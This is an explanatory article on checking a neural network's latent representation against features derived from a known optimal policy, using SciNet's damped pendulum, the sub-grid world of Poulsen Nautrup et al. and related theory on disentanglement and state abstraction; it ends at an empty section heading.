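# Checking a Neural Network's Learned Representation Against One Derived from a Known Optimal Policy

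## What is compared with what

A neural network that has learned a task computes many intermediate values between its input and its output, and researchers often want to know what those values represent. One way to find out is to list in advance the quantities the network should have extracted from its input, then test whether its internal values follow them. If the best possible way to do the task is already known, the list can come from that solution. *Operationally meaningful representations of physical systems in neural networks* (Poulsen Nautrup et al., 2022) applies this check to a small navigation task, the running example below.

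The check is needed because good performance reveals little about what goes on inside a network. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same image of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of one pixel and returns its colour, so running it over every pixel produces the whole image, and each inner neuron's output can be drawn as an image in the same way. One network came from Picbreeder, an experiment in open-ended search that evolved networks instead of training them towards a fixed goal. The other was trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, which adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its error. Their inner images differed sharply. The evolved network kept independent aspects of the picture largely separate, while the network trained by gradient descent split single aspects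 into duplicate pieces and mixed the pieces together. This one pair is enough to show that networks with identical behaviour can have very different internals. The paper, which is a position paper, also proposes that large models have the same problem, but that hypothesis is so far unproven.

An example from elementary mechanics also shows that a network's accuracy does not reveal which quantities it stores. A physicist predicts where a moving object will be from its initial position x₀ and initial velocity v. Poulsen Nautrup et al. point out that the sum and difference of these two numbers (in some fixed units) hold the same information, though hardly anyone would find them useful. A network that stored s = x₀ + v and d = x₀ − v could recover the position as (s + d)/2 and the velocity as (s − d)/2, so its predictions would be as good as those of a network that stored x₀ and v.

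### Basic terms

An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. The output is the neuron's value, or activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and training adjusts the weights and constants.

The networks discussed here have a middle layer that is much narrower than the rest. All information about the input has to pass through the units in this layer, which are called latent neurons. The encoder is the part of the network before this layer, and it turns an observation, such as a recorded trajectory, into latent values. A decoder comes after the layer and turns latent values into an answer or a prediction. A network can have several decoders for different tasks. The learned representation is the mapping from observations to latent values that training has produced.

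The check compares the learned representation with a hypothesised one, which is the set of features that an investigator expects the latent neurons to store. The investigator states this set before anyone looks at the neurons. A feature is a quantity that describes the environment, such as the position of an agent or the mass of a particle.

### SciNet and the damped pendulum

The comparison goes back to SciNet, a network introduced in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (preprint 2018; *Physical Review Letters*, January 2020). Iten, Metger and colleagues built it to see whether a network could learn physical concepts from experimental data with no physics built in. Its design follows a simplified picture of how physicists work, in which a physicist compresses observations into a few parameters and then answers questions using only those parameters. SciNet's encoder compresses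 an observation into latent values, and its decoder receives those values and a question, such as where a particle will be at a later time. Each training example consists of an observation, a question and the correct answer.

The latent neurons in this design only have to carry the information needed to answer the questions, not everything in the observation. Their contents therefore depend on the task, so someone who understands the task can work out what to expect in them.

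The narrow layer also makes the network practical to inspect. In *Physics Insights from Neural Networks* (2020), a commentary on the SciNet paper, Krenn notes that a network can have millions to billions of weights, too many to read. SciNet's middle layer had fewer than ten neurons in every example. Iten and colleagues proposed comparing these neurons' values with a "hypothesized parameterization" and looking for a simple map from one to the other. The map must be simple because some map always connects two descriptions that hold the same information. If any map were allowed, almost every network that performs well would pass.

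The damped pendulum used by Iten and colleagues is a small example of this comparison. Its swings shrink over time, following mẍ = −κx − bẋ, where m is the mass, x is the position, κ is the spring constant that sets the pace of the oscillation, and b is the damping factor. They simulated many such pendulums, with κ between 5 and 10 kg/s² and b between 0.5 and 1 kg/s, and kept the mass, starting amplitude and phase the same. The encoder received 50 positions from the first five seconds. The decoder received a time of up to ten seconds and had to output the position at that time. Since only κ and b differ between pendulums, two features should be enough to predict the position at any of those times.

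Iten and colleagues gave the network three latent neurons, one more than it needed. After training, its predictions had a root mean square error below 2 per cent of the amplitude. They then plotted each latent neuron against the two textbook parameters, κ and b. The first neuron depended almost linearly on b and hardly at all on κ. The second depended only on κ, again almost linearly, and the third stayed close to zero.

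Iten and colleagues also describe the two stored quantities as frequency and damping. This is slightly loose, because the frequency, √(κ/m) · √(1 − b²/4mκ), also depends on the damping. Over the range of values in the experiment, however, damping lowers the frequency by at most 2.5 per cent, so a neuron that followed the frequency would look much like one that followed the spring constant. A comparison can separate two candidate features only if the data include cases where they vary differently.

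SciNet's stated aim was discovery, but physicists already knew the answers to all four of its test problems, and the hypothesised parameters came from textbooks. Having known answers makes the tests a fair trial of the method. Iten and colleagues left open how to interpret a latent layer that holds something new, and called this challenging.

### The sub-grid world

Poulsen Nautrup et al., who include several members of the SciNet team, extended the comparison to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment may return a reward. The right answer is a course of action instead of a single number, so the comparison needs a different kind of solution in place of the textbook formula.

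That solution is a policy. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation. The merit of a policy lies in its return, the sum of future rewards with later rewards discounted:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ is the reward at the step after that, and so on, and the discount factor γ satisfies 0 ≤ γ < 1. If an agent collects a single reward of 1 at step n, its return is γⁿ⁻¹, so for any γ above 0 an early reward is worth more than a late one. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return, which is the return averaged over chance outcomes. There may be several optimal policies. For example, if the goal is two cells east and one cell north, an agent can make the three moves in any order and arrive at the same time.

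Poulsen Nautrup et al. built an environment called the sub-grid world, a grid of 12 × 12 × 12 cells (1,728 in all). Three agents start at random positions, and each has its own reward to find. An agent can move along any of the three axes but cannot leave the grid. Its reward is always at a fixed spot within a plane that passes through its starting position. For the first agent, the plane is parallel to the x and y axes, and the reward is at x = 6, y = 11, with the same z-coordinate as the agent's starting position. The following table gives the three tasks, with a start at (3, 4, 9) as a worked example.

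| Agent | Plane of the reward | Position in the plane | Reward for a start at (3, 4, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (x, y) | (6, 11) | (6, 11, 9) |
| 2 | (y, z) | (11, 6) | (3, 11, 6) |
| 3 | (x, z) | (6, 6) | (6, 4, 6) |

Each agent observes nothing but its own position, so it can learn where the reward is only by running into it over many attempts. An attempt lasts at most 400 steps. If the agent has not found the reward by then, it starts again from a random position, and the reward moves to the matching place in the new plane.

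The environment is simple, but its observations contain more information than the task requires, which is necessary for the check. Every agent observes all three coordinates at every step, though it needs only the two that locate it within its plane to play well. A representation could keep or drop the unneeded coordinate without affecting the agent's success.

Poulsen Nautrup et al. first trained the three agents, then trained a separate network on their behaviour. The latent neurons under examination belong to this second network, not to the agents. The network has one encoder, which receives the position, and three decoders, one for each agent. Each decoder predicts the return that its agent can expect after a given action. Trained filters between the encoder and the decoders block the latent neurons that a decoder does not need. The hypothesis is therefore about what a shared encoder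 must pass on so that three decoders can predict the returns of three different agents.

### The check in five steps

Poulsen Nautrup et al. describe their test in a few sentences and do not number its parts. Taken apart, it has five steps.

1. Solve the task. The investigator finds an optimal policy by argument or calculation, without using the network. In the sub-grid world this policy is to take a shortest path to the reward.
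2. Derive the features needed. The investigator asks what one would have to know about the environment in order to predict an agent that follows the optimal policy. The answer is the hypothesised representation, which for the three agents together consists of the coordinates x, y and z.
3. Vary the features. The investigator feeds the encoder a series of observations in which chosen features run through their range while the others stay fixed. Such a series is a sweep.
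4. Record the neurons. For every observation in the sweep, the investigator notes the value of each latent neuron.
5. Compare. The investigator looks at whether each neuron changes with the feature that the hypothesis assigns to it, and whether it stays still when the other features change.

The pendulum experiment uses the same method, but with the equation of motion in place of the optimal policy. In the sub-grid world, the comparison showed one neuron for each coordinate, as Poulsen Nautrup et al. had expected.

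Kumar and colleagues observe that researchers routinely measure a network's outputs against an ideal but often analyse its internals without one, because in most domains no ideal is available. A known optimal policy provides one, and its main advantage is that researchers can derive the expected features from the task's solution alone, so anyone can check the derivation without access to the network.

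Without such an argument, the investigator starts from the plots and looks for a description that fits. Suppose a latent neuron in the sub-grid world rises steadily as the agent moves along the x-axis. The neuron might store the x-coordinate, but its values would fit the distance from the wall at x's lower end equally well. If the sweep covered only cells with x below 6, they would also fit a measure of how near the agent is to its goal. An investigator who chooses among these descriptions after seeing the curve will nearly always find one that matches, so the match is weak evidence. The plots can contradict an expectation derived beforehand, including an expectation that some information should be absent. For example, the decoder for the first agent should receive nothing about z.

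The expected representation is derived for an agent that acts optimally, but the decoders learn to predict trained agents, which may not be optimal. If a trained agent left its plane on the way to the reward, its return could depend on a coordinate that an optimal agent ignores. The latent neurons might then correctly store that coordinate, and the comparison would show a mismatch. An investigator would have to check how close the agents come to optimal behavior before attributing the mismatch to the encoder.

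The optimal policy also does not determine how the latent neurons divide the information among themselves. The first agent's decoder could use x + y and x − y instead of x and y, as in the mechanics example. But the second agent's decoder needs y and z, and if the neurons stored x + y and x − y, it would have to receive both of them plus the neuron for z, which makes three neurons instead of two. Separate neurons for x, y and z are the expected outcome only because Poulsen Nautrup et al. trained the network to send each decoder as few latent neurons as possible.

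## How the latent neurons are trained

A network can answer correctly without keeping each feature in its own latent neuron, as the example of position and velocity showed. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) proves this for networks whose last step is a weighted sum, with weights chosen by maximum likelihood (the standard method of making the correct answers in the training data as probable as possible). Let f(x) be the list of true features of an observation x, W the weights that turn them into an answer, and L any invertible matrix that mixes the features. A network that stores Lf(x) can use the weights WL⁻¹, which gives the output WL⁻¹Lf(x) = Wf(x). Both networks give the same answers, so they fit the training data equally well, and training need not produce the unmixed one.

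Training on observations alone has a similar problem. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that two or more independent features can be mixed in infinitely many ways so that every mixed value depends on every feature but the joint distribution stays the same. For example, if a and b are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, so do (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. An algorithm that receives only observations cannot tell the two pairs apart unless its designers build in further assumptions. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods that build in such assumptions. The random starting point and the hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the strength of a penalty) seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The researchers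 found no way to tell, without knowing the true features, which models had separated them well.

SciNet made an assumption of this kind, that the latent neurons should be statistically independent of each other over the training data. This suits the pendulum, because the simulation varied the spring constant and the damping independently. It is much less suitable for data with correlated parameters, such as particles whose charge tends to increase with their mass. Iten and colleagues restricted their claims to uncorrelated data and wrote that correlated parameters would need "further operational criteria".

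### Operationally meaningful representations

Poulsen Nautrup et al. proposed a criterion that separates features according to the tasks that need them. They imagine one agent with a full description of a physical system and several other agents, each of which must predict the result of a different experiment on it. The first agent sends each of the others as few numbers as possible. The network's encoder corresponds to the first agent, and its decoders correspond to the others.

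They call a representation operationally meaningful, with respect to a given set of experiments, if it meets three conditions:

- **Sufficient.** For each experiment there is a decoder that gives approximately the correct answer to every question about every system, using only the latent values and the question.
- **Minimal.** No other sufficient representation has fewer latent neurons.
- **Efficiently communicable.** For each experiment, some subset of the latent neurons is sufficient on its own, and no other representation has a smaller total when the sizes of these subsets are added up.

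Suppose a particle has mass m and charge q. One decoder predicts its collision with an uncharged object, which depends only on m. Another predicts the force on it in an electric field, which depends only on q. An encoder could store m and q or, as in the mechanics example, their sum and difference. If it stores the sum and difference, each decoder needs both values to recover the one quantity it uses.

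| Stored values | Latent neurons | Sent to the collision decoder | Sent to the field decoder | Total sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m and q | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| m + q and m − q | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Both representations are sufficient and minimal, but the sum and difference are not efficiently communicable. If the particle also has a colour, a minimal representation leaves it out, because neither experiment depends on it.

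The definition does not fix the scale on which a neuron stores a feature. A neuron that stored −m or m³ instead of m would work equally well for the collision decoder, and the counts in the table would not change. The definition also does not separate features that every task uses together.

The theorem of Lachapelle and colleagues includes a condition on how varied the tasks must be. For every feature, the tasks that do not use it must together use all the other features. The sub-grid world meets this condition because its three agents need (x, y), (y, z) and (x, z). The one task without x uses both y and z, and the same holds for the other two coordinates. With only the first two agents, no task would use x without y, so the encoder could store x + y, y and z. The first decoder would use x + y and y, and the second would use y and z. That is two neurons each, for a total of four, the same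 as with separate coordinates. The third agent rules out this encoding because its decoder would need all three neurons to work out x and z.

Lachapelle and colleagues prove that under this and some further conditions, each unit of the best representation holds one true feature, up to scale. Their proof covers decoders that take weighted sums, each restricted to as few units as its task requires, and it assumes infinitely many tasks. The sub-grid world has three tasks and non-linear decoders, so the theorem makes separate coordinates plausible there but doesn't guarantee them. They also ran an experiment on correlated data, the case SciNet left open. The tasks were to predict weighted sums of a few properties of simple three-dimensional scenes. Penalizing the number of units used recovered the separate properties even when they were strongly correlated, while a method that assumed independence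 did much worse.

### Losses and filters

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. Poulsen Nautrup et al. give each condition its own loss and train the network on a weighted sum of the three:

- Sufficiency: L_s = Σᵢ (aᵢ − aᵢ*)², where aᵢ is decoder i's answer and aᵢ* is the correct one.
- Minimality: L_m = the number of latent neurons that pass a global filter placed directly after the encoder.
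- Efficient communicability: L_c = Σᵢ nᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of latent neurons that pass the filter in front of decoder i.

Gradient descent cannot work with L_m and L_c in this form. It adjusts each weight according to how the loss changes when that weight changes slightly, but a count of neurons either stays the same or jumps by one. The network therefore uses filters that add varying amounts of noise instead of switching neurons on and off. A filter works as follows for latent neuron j.

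1. The encoder computes a value μⱼ from the observation.
2. A separate unit, the selection neuron, supplies log σⱼ. It has no input, only a constant that training adjusts, so the amount of noise is the same for every observation. The logarithm is convenient because it can take any value, while σⱼ itself must be positive.
3. The filter draws a random value from a normal distribution with mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ. In practice this means computing μⱼ + σⱼε, where ε is standard normal noise, so that gradients can pass through to both μⱼ and σⱼ.
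4. The decoder receives the random value in place of μⱼ.
5. The term −Σⱼ log σⱼ replaces the count of transmitted neurons in the loss. It falls as the noise grows.

Poulsen Nautrup et al. measure the noise σⱼ relative to how much μⱼ varies over the training data. Otherwise the encoder could make the noise harmless by multiplying every μⱼ by a thousand. At log σⱼ = −3, the noise is about 5 per cent of the neuron's normal spread, and the decoder can read the value well. At log σⱼ = 0, the noise is as large as the spread. In their notes to the published code in *Reinforced SciNet*, Poulsen Nautrup, Metger and colleagues treat a neuron as blocked if log σⱼ is above 0.

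The replacement loss has no lower bound because log σⱼ can grow without limit. In practice, σⱼ stops growing because a decoder cannot perfectly ignore a very noisy input, so its answers get worse.

A simple case shows how the weight of this loss sets the noise. Suppose a decoder must output the value of one neuron and simply passes on what it receives. Its average squared error is σ², so with a weight w on the noise term the total loss is σ² − w log σ, which is smallest at σ = √(w/2). With w = 0.02, the noise settles at a tenth of the neuron's spread and the value gets through. With w = 2, it settles at the full spread, and the filter blocks a neuron whose value the decoder must output. If the weight is very close to zero, blocking neurons barely reduces the loss, and mixed features add almost nothing to it.

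Finding suitable weights usually takes several rounds of training with different settings. Poulsen Nautrup et al. choose the network that separates the most latent variables while keeping the prediction error low, and they read the separation from the filters. This choice requires no knowledge of the true features, so it avoids the difficulty that Locatello and colleagues met and cannot steer the neurons towards the features on an investigator's list. However, it favours networks with separated neurons, so a published result shows what the method can find after a search but not how often a single run finds it.

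### The charged-particle experiment

Poulsen Nautrup et al. first tested the design on simulated particles. Each training example has two particles with masses m₁ and m₂ and charges q₁ and q₂, all of which vary between examples. The encoder receives two series of ten positions for each particle, 40 values in all, but not the masses or charges themselves. The first series records the particle's motion after a reference object of fixed mass and speed strikes it. The second records its motion from rest under the electric force of a fixed reference charge. The collision series depends on the particle's mass, and the electric series depends on its ratio of charge to mass, so the two series together determine its mass and charge.

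Four decoders then answer questions about getting a particle into a hole. The question given to each decoder is the speed of a fixed-mass projectile that strikes the particle.

- Decoders 1 and 2 predict the upward angle at which the projectile must strike particle 1 or particle 2 so that it flies through the air and lands in the hole. Only gravity acts on the particle after the impact, so its charge is irrelevant.
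- Decoder 3 predicts the angle, in the plane of the table, that makes particle 1 roll into the hole while the charge of particle 2, which stays fixed, pushes or pulls on it. Decoder 4 does the same with the particles exchanged.

After training, Poulsen Nautrup et al. varied the masses with both charges held at 0.5, then varied the charges with both masses held at 5, and plotted each latent neuron. They repeated the experiment with two encoders, each given the data for only one particle.

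| Network | Latent neuron | What it stores | Decoders that receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One encoder | 1 | m₁ (linear) | 1 and 3 |
| One encoder | 2 | m₂ (linear) | 2 and 4 |
| One encoder | 3 | Roughly q₁ · q₂ | 3 and 4 |
| Two encoders | 1 | q₁ (steadily rising or falling) | 3 and 4 |
| Two encoders | 2 | m₁ | 1 and 3 |
| Two encoders | 3 | m₂ | 2 and 4 |
| Two encoders | 4 | q₂ (steadily rising or falling) | 3 and 4 |

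The single encoder stored the product of the charges because the force between two charges depends only on their product. Expecting it to store each charge separately would have led to a wrong prediction of four neurons. With two encoders, the decoders' tasks are the same, but neither encoder has the data to calculate the product, so each passes on the charge it has data on. The expected features therefore depend on both the tasks and which data each part of the network receives.

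The single-encoder network started with only three latent neurons, so this run did not test whether the filters can find the right number. The conditions also do not guarantee the result in the table, as basic mechanics shows. For a given projectile speed, a struck particle with mass m₁ starts at a speed proportional to 1/(M + m₁), where M is the projectile's mass, and the electric force then accelerates it in proportion to q₁q₂/m₁. The shape of its path depends on the acceleration divided by the square of the starting speed. The masses and charges therefore affect decoder 3's answer only through one number, c₁ = q₁q₂(M + m₁)²/m₁. Decoder 4's answer depends on them only through the corresponding number c₂.

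An encoder with four neurons for m₁, m₂, c₁ and c₂ would send one value to each decoder, four in total, while the network in the experiment sent six. But three neurons are enough for sufficiency, so the four-neuron version is not minimal. Read strictly, the definition has no solution here, because the smallest representation is not the one with the fewest transmissions. If each neuron adds a penalty a and each transmission a penalty b, the total is 3a + 6b for three neurons and 4a + 4b for four, so four neurons are better when b is more than half of a. Three-neuron representations can also tie, since storing m₁, m₂ and c₁ takes six transmissions too, with decoder 4 needing all three values. The masses and the product of charges, which a physicist would write down, are therefore one good solution among several.

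### Learning from trained agents

In the particle experiment, the simulation can compute the correct angle and compare it with the decoder's output. Reinforcement learning often provides no such target. An agent in the sub-grid world receives no feedback until it reaches its reward, and a single early move has no correct answer. Poulsen Nautrup et al. therefore had the decoders predict the returns of agents they had already trained.

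The agents' own behaviour supplies the training data. With l as the maximum number of steps to look ahead (the horizon), the procedure repeats these steps:

1. Draw two random whole numbers, k and n, between 1 and l.
2. Let the trained agent act for k steps, and record the observation it reaches.
3. Take n random actions from those that the agent favours.
4. Let the agent continue for l steps, and add up the discounted rewards from those steps.
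5. Store the observation, the n actions and the return.

An agent favours an action if its policy gives that action a probability of at least 1/|A|, the probability of choosing it purely at random from the |A| possible actions. The procedure drops all other actions and stores them with a return of 0.

The sub-grid world has six moves, two along each axis, so the threshold is 1/6. Suppose the first agent stands at (3, 4, 9), with its reward at (6, 11, 9), and its policy gives 48 per cent to a step up in x, 48 per cent to a step up in y, and 1 per cent to each of the other four moves. Only the two useful moves pass the threshold. This removes the occasional step out of the plane from the data, and with it one source of mismatch between a trained agent and an optimal one. The rule can also discard good moves. If the agent had learned to move along x first and gave the step up in y only 4 per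 cent, the decoder would learn a return of 0 for the y step, even though it is just as good.

Dropping rare actions also makes the agent's position informative enough to predict its return. An agent cannot observe which plane its reward is in. If the first agent started at z = 5 and moved to z = 9, its reward would still be at z = 5, but the agent could not infer this from its current position. An agent that never leaves its plane has the same z-coordinate as its reward, so the restricted environment is a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next observation and reward depend only on the current observation and action.

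*Training data from Reinforced SciNet* (2021), the data record for this experiment, lists three million episodes for training the agents and five million for training the representation. The decoders predicted the return after a single action (n = 1). The record also lists what appear to be the loss weights: 0.04 for the decoders' filters, 0.02 for the global filter, 1 for predicting the agents and 10 for an autoencoder. The autoencoder is an additional decoder that reconstructs the agent's position from the latent values, which Poulsen Nautrup et al. describe as a way to stabilise the representation. Reconstructing the position requires x, y and z whether or not any agent uses them, so finding all three in the latent layer is not good evidence that they are there because of the agents' tasks. Their separation into different neurons is better evidence of the tasks' influence, because the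 autoencoder could reconstruct the position equally well from neurons that mix the coordinates.

The network started with eight latent neurons, and the global filter blocked five of them. In principle, one neuron could have been enough, because with coordinates numbered from 0 to 11, the value x + 12y + 144z identifies each of the 1,728 positions. A decoder could recover x from this value only if the noise were tiny compared with the range of the value. Poulsen Nautrup et al. note that one neuron could encode several coordinates, but report that this does not happen in practice when there are enough states.

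### Recovering a policy from a decoder

Poulsen Nautrup et al. prove that a decoder that predicts returns contains enough information to play the game, provided its predictions are accurate enough. Their theorem compares a policy π with a new policy that always takes the action with the highest predicted return. It applies when the favoured actions of π restrict the environment to a Markov decision process. Within that restricted environment, the new policy's expected return is at least as high as π's from every starting observation. If the predictions are perfect, this follows because the best available action is at least as good as the average over the actions that π would take. The theorem concerns only sufficiency and would hold equally for a decoder that worked from mixed features.

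Imperfect predictions are harmless as long as they still put the best action first. The proof requires the mean squared error to stay within

ε = γ²ˡ δ_R² δ_π / (16 |A| l),

where γ is the discount factor, δ_R is the smallest non-zero difference between two possible rewards, and δ_π is the probability of the rarest observation that occurs under π. The formula takes γˡδ_R as the smallest gap between two returns and allows an error of a quarter of that gap, which gives γ²ˡδ_R²/16 when squared. The other factors are there because the error is an average. A large mistake on one rare observation, for one action and one sequence length, barely changes the average, so the average must be very small to exclude it.

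For example, assume γ = 0.9, l = 30, a single reward of 1 (so δ_R = 1), six actions, and equal probability for all 1,728 positions. The bound is then about 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.00002 on returns between 0 and 1. Doubling the horizon to 60 lowers the bound to about 3.2 × 10⁻¹³.

Even this bound may be too loose when γ is close to 1. In the same example, the formula's smallest gap is 0.9³⁰, or about 0.042. But the returns for reaching a reward at step 29 and at step 30 are 0.9²⁸ and 0.9²⁹, which differ by only about 0.005. If an agent has to choose between two such outcomes, a decoder could satisfy the bound and still rank them wrongly. Poulsen Nautrup et al. present the bound as a worst-case analysis and expect decoders with larger errors to still yield a working policy in practice.

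## Deriving the expected representation from the optimal policy

Poulsen Nautrup et al. expected to find x, y and z in the latent neurons because of how an optimal agent moves through the sub-grid world. They give the argument in a few sentences, but it has five steps when written out in full, with coordinates numbered from 0 to 11.

1. Because of discounting, an optimal agent reaches its goal in as few steps as possible.
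2. Each step changes one coordinate by 1. The first agent's goal lies in its own plane at x = 6, y = 11, so it is d = |x − 6| + |y − 11| steps away. A step along z leads out of the plane, and the agent would have to undo it later, so no shortest path contains one.
3. A move belongs to a shortest path if it lowers d. Both d and the moves that lower it depend only on x and y, so these two coordinates are enough to work out the shortest paths and the return they earn.
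4. By the same reasoning, y and z are enough for the second agent, and x and z for the third.
5. Three shared neurons that store x, y and z can supply each decoder with the two coordinates it uses, which suits an encoder trained to send few values.

This shows that two coordinates are sufficient for each decoder, but not that both are necessary. A decoder may need only part of the information in them. An encoder trained to send little information could then leave out the rest, and a network that had learned its task correctly would fail the comparison. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) describes a similar gap in classical control theory, which shows that an agent can act optimally by using a model of its environment, but not that it must have one.

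### State abstraction

In reinforcement learning, a state abstraction groups states that differ only in ways irrelevant to a stated purpose, such as choosing the best action. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) defines five such abstractions for Markov decision processes. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) restates them and gives an example in which the choice of abstraction changes the list of features.

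The groupings use an action's value, which is the expected return if the agent takes that action now and follows a given policy afterwards. The action's optimal value is its value when that policy is optimal.

| What the grouping preserves | What states in the same group must share |
|---|---|
| The dynamics | The reward for each action and the probability of moving to each group |
| All action values | The value of every action under every policy |
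| Optimal action values | The optimal value of every action |
| The best action and its value | A best action and its optimal value |
| The best action | A best action |

In an example from Walsh and colleagues, an agent moves through a small grid, and its state consists of a position (X and Y), a colour and a counter. One action raises the colour and carries a penalty that grows with the current colour. Another raises the counter for a fixed penalty. Preserving all the optimal action values requires X, Y and the colour. Preserving the best action and its value requires only X and Y, because the colour affects only the penalty for an action the agent doesn't need to take. Preserving the best action alone requires only X. The counter is unnecessary in all three cases. The same environment therefore gives three different lists of expected features, depending on what the representation must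 preserve.

Walsh and colleagues also report that an agent that plans with X alone ends up with a worse policy. The states that X groups together share a best action but differ in value, and standard planning methods need the values to find that action. An agent may therefore need a more detailed representation to learn a policy than to carry it out.

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, extend the theory to environments in which the agent cannot observe the full state and has to rely on its history of observations and actions. They call one encoder finer than or equal to another if any two histories that receive the same value from the first also receive the same value from the second. They then prove an order for four kinds of encoder, from finest to coarsest:

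- encoders that can predict the reward and the next observation (belief states are of this kind);
- encoders that can predict the reward and their own next latent value;
- encoders that preserve the optimal action values;
- encoders that preserve the optimal action.

The last link in this order holds because two histories with the same optimal value for every action also have the same highest-value action.

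All these definitions restrict what an encoder may ignore, but none requires it to ignore anything, so an encoder that gives every state its own value satisfies them all. To find out what a task requires an encoder to distinguish, an investigator has to look for the coarsest grouping of states (the one with the fewest groups) that still satisfies the chosen definition.

### What the first agent's task requires

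To choose a good move, the first agent needs to distinguish only whether x is below, at or above 6 and whether y has reached 11. This divides the 1,728 positions into six classes.

| | y below 11 | y = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| x below 6 | Step up in x or y (792 positions) | Step up in x (72) |
| x = 6 | Step up in y (132) | At the goal (12) |
| x above 6 | Step down in x or up in y (660) | Step down in x (60) |

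A network trained only to output the useful moves could store only these six classes. Its neuron would show three flat levels in a sweep along x, with jumps around x = 6, instead of twelve different values. This would look like a poor match for the x-coordinate, even though the network would have enough information to output the useful moves.

The decoders of Poulsen Nautrup et al. predict returns, which also depend on the distance to the goal. With a reward of 1, a useful move at distance d has a return of γᵈ⁻¹. The decoder for the first agent therefore needs only the class and d, which together give 54 groups, and not the exact x- and y-coordinates, which distinguish 144 cells. For example, (3, 8) and (4, 7) are both at distance 6 (3 + 3 and 2 + 4) and have the same useful moves, a step up in x or in y, so the first agent's task does not require different latent values for them.

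With γ = 0.9, the returns at distances 1 and 2 from the goal differ by 0.1, but those at distances 16 and 17 differ by only about 0.02. Confusing a cell at distance 16 with one at distance 17 therefore adds little to the decoder's squared error, so the representation may well be less precise far from the goal.

Longer sequences of moves would require finer distinctions. Three steps up in x take the agent from (3, 8) to (6, 8), three steps from the goal, but from (4, 7) they overshoot to (7, 7), five steps away. A decoder that predicted the return after three moves would have to separate these two cells. If it had to predict the rewards for every sequence of moves within the plane, it would have to separate all 144 cells. If one of two cells is nearer the goal, an agent taking a shortest path from it earns the reward sooner than it could from the other. If the cells are equally far from the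 goal, a shortest path from one misses the goal when followed from the other.

The decoders in the experiment predicted returns after single moves only, but the autoencoder also had to separate the two cells because it reconstructed the agent's position. Ni and colleagues prove that, in a Markov decision process, an encoder that allows this reconstruction also satisfies all the other conditions they consider. Different values for (3, 8) and (4, 7) in the published network could therefore come from the reconstruction alone.

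Predicting the returns of bad moves would require information about the z-coordinate. Suppose an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is and uses up one step. From most cells, a move along z lengthens the first agent's path by two steps, one to leave the plane and one to return. At z = 0, a move down hits the wall and adds only one step. A decoder that had to predict the optimal values of all six moves would therefore need information about whether z was at either end of its range, just as Walsh and colleagues need the colour to preserve all the action values. Poulsen Nautrup et al. avoid this by setting the return to 0 for every action that the trained agent does not favour. Their decoders' task is therefore closest to preserving the best actions and their values.

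| What the first agent's decoder predicts | Groups needed | Are (3, 8) and (4, 7) separate? |
|---|---|---|
| The useful moves | 6 | No |
| The useful moves and their returns | 54 | No |
| Rewards for all sequences of moves in the plane | 144 | Yes |
| The full position | 1,728 | Yes |

### What sharing adds

The argument for necessity becomes much stronger when all three decoders use the same encoder. Let a = |x − 6|, b = 11 − y and c = |z − 6|. The three agents' distances from their goals are

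d₁ = a + b, d₂ = b + c, d₃ = a + c.

These equations have a single solution, in which a = (d₁ + d₃ − d₂)/2. The useful moves then show whether x and z are above or below 6, so the three decoders' outputs together determine the full position.

In the earlier example of (3, 8) and (4, 7) with z = 9, the first agent's distance is 6 at both positions. The second agent's distances are 6 and 7, and the third agent's are 6 and 5, so the encoder must distinguish the two positions for the second and third agents' decoders to give exact answers. The encoder must also distinguish every other pair of positions in the grid, so an encoder that allows all three decoders to answer exactly must preserve all the information in x, y and z.

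The encoder need not store this information as x, y and z. Suppose each decoder had to predict only the return from its agent's best move, without identifying that move. The encoder could then store d₁, d₂ and d₃ and send one number to each decoder. That takes three transmissions, whereas sending two coordinates to each decoder takes six. The distances would be the better representation, even though the shortest paths would be the same. In the actual experiment, the coordinates are a reasonable expectation because the decoders predict a return for each move, and the distance d₁ alone does not determine whether the first agent should step up or down in x.

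Nayebi obtains a more general result about necessity by studying bets. An agent chooses between two options, L and R, of which exactly one will succeed. Let m be the difference between L's chance of success and one half, ignoring the sign, and let w be the probability that the agent picks the less likely option. Its regret δ, the fraction of the best possible success rate that it loses, is then

δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

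If the better option succeeds 75 per cent of the time, m is 0.25 and the regret is two thirds of w, so an agent with a regret of 2 per cent picks the worse option only 3 per cent of the time. Suppose that L is better in one situation and R in another, by this same margin, and that the agent's internal state is the same in both. The agent must then choose L with the same probability in each, so its two values of w add up to 1 and its average regret is one third. An agent with low regret must therefore distinguish the two situations. With m = 0.01, the average regret would be only about 2 per cent, so an agent could have low regret without distinguishing them.

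The same reasoning extends to models of the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) argues that agents able to pursue a sufficiently flexible range of goals must have learned such a model. Its result assumes that the agent performs well even on its worst goal, while Nayebi's assumes only good average performance. Both results concern agents tested on many goals, so they do not imply that an agent with one fixed goal, such as those in the sub-grid world, has a full model of its surroundings. As Nayebi notes, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between states if its goals never test the difference.

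Nayebi also proves that, under minimality assumptions, two agents whose regret approaches zero must make the same decision-relevant distinctions, up to an invertible recoding. This supports comparing representations by the information they hold, but it gives no reason to expect x and y to have separate coordinates, because the pair x + y and x − y is an invertible recoding of x and y.

### Several coordinates in one neuron

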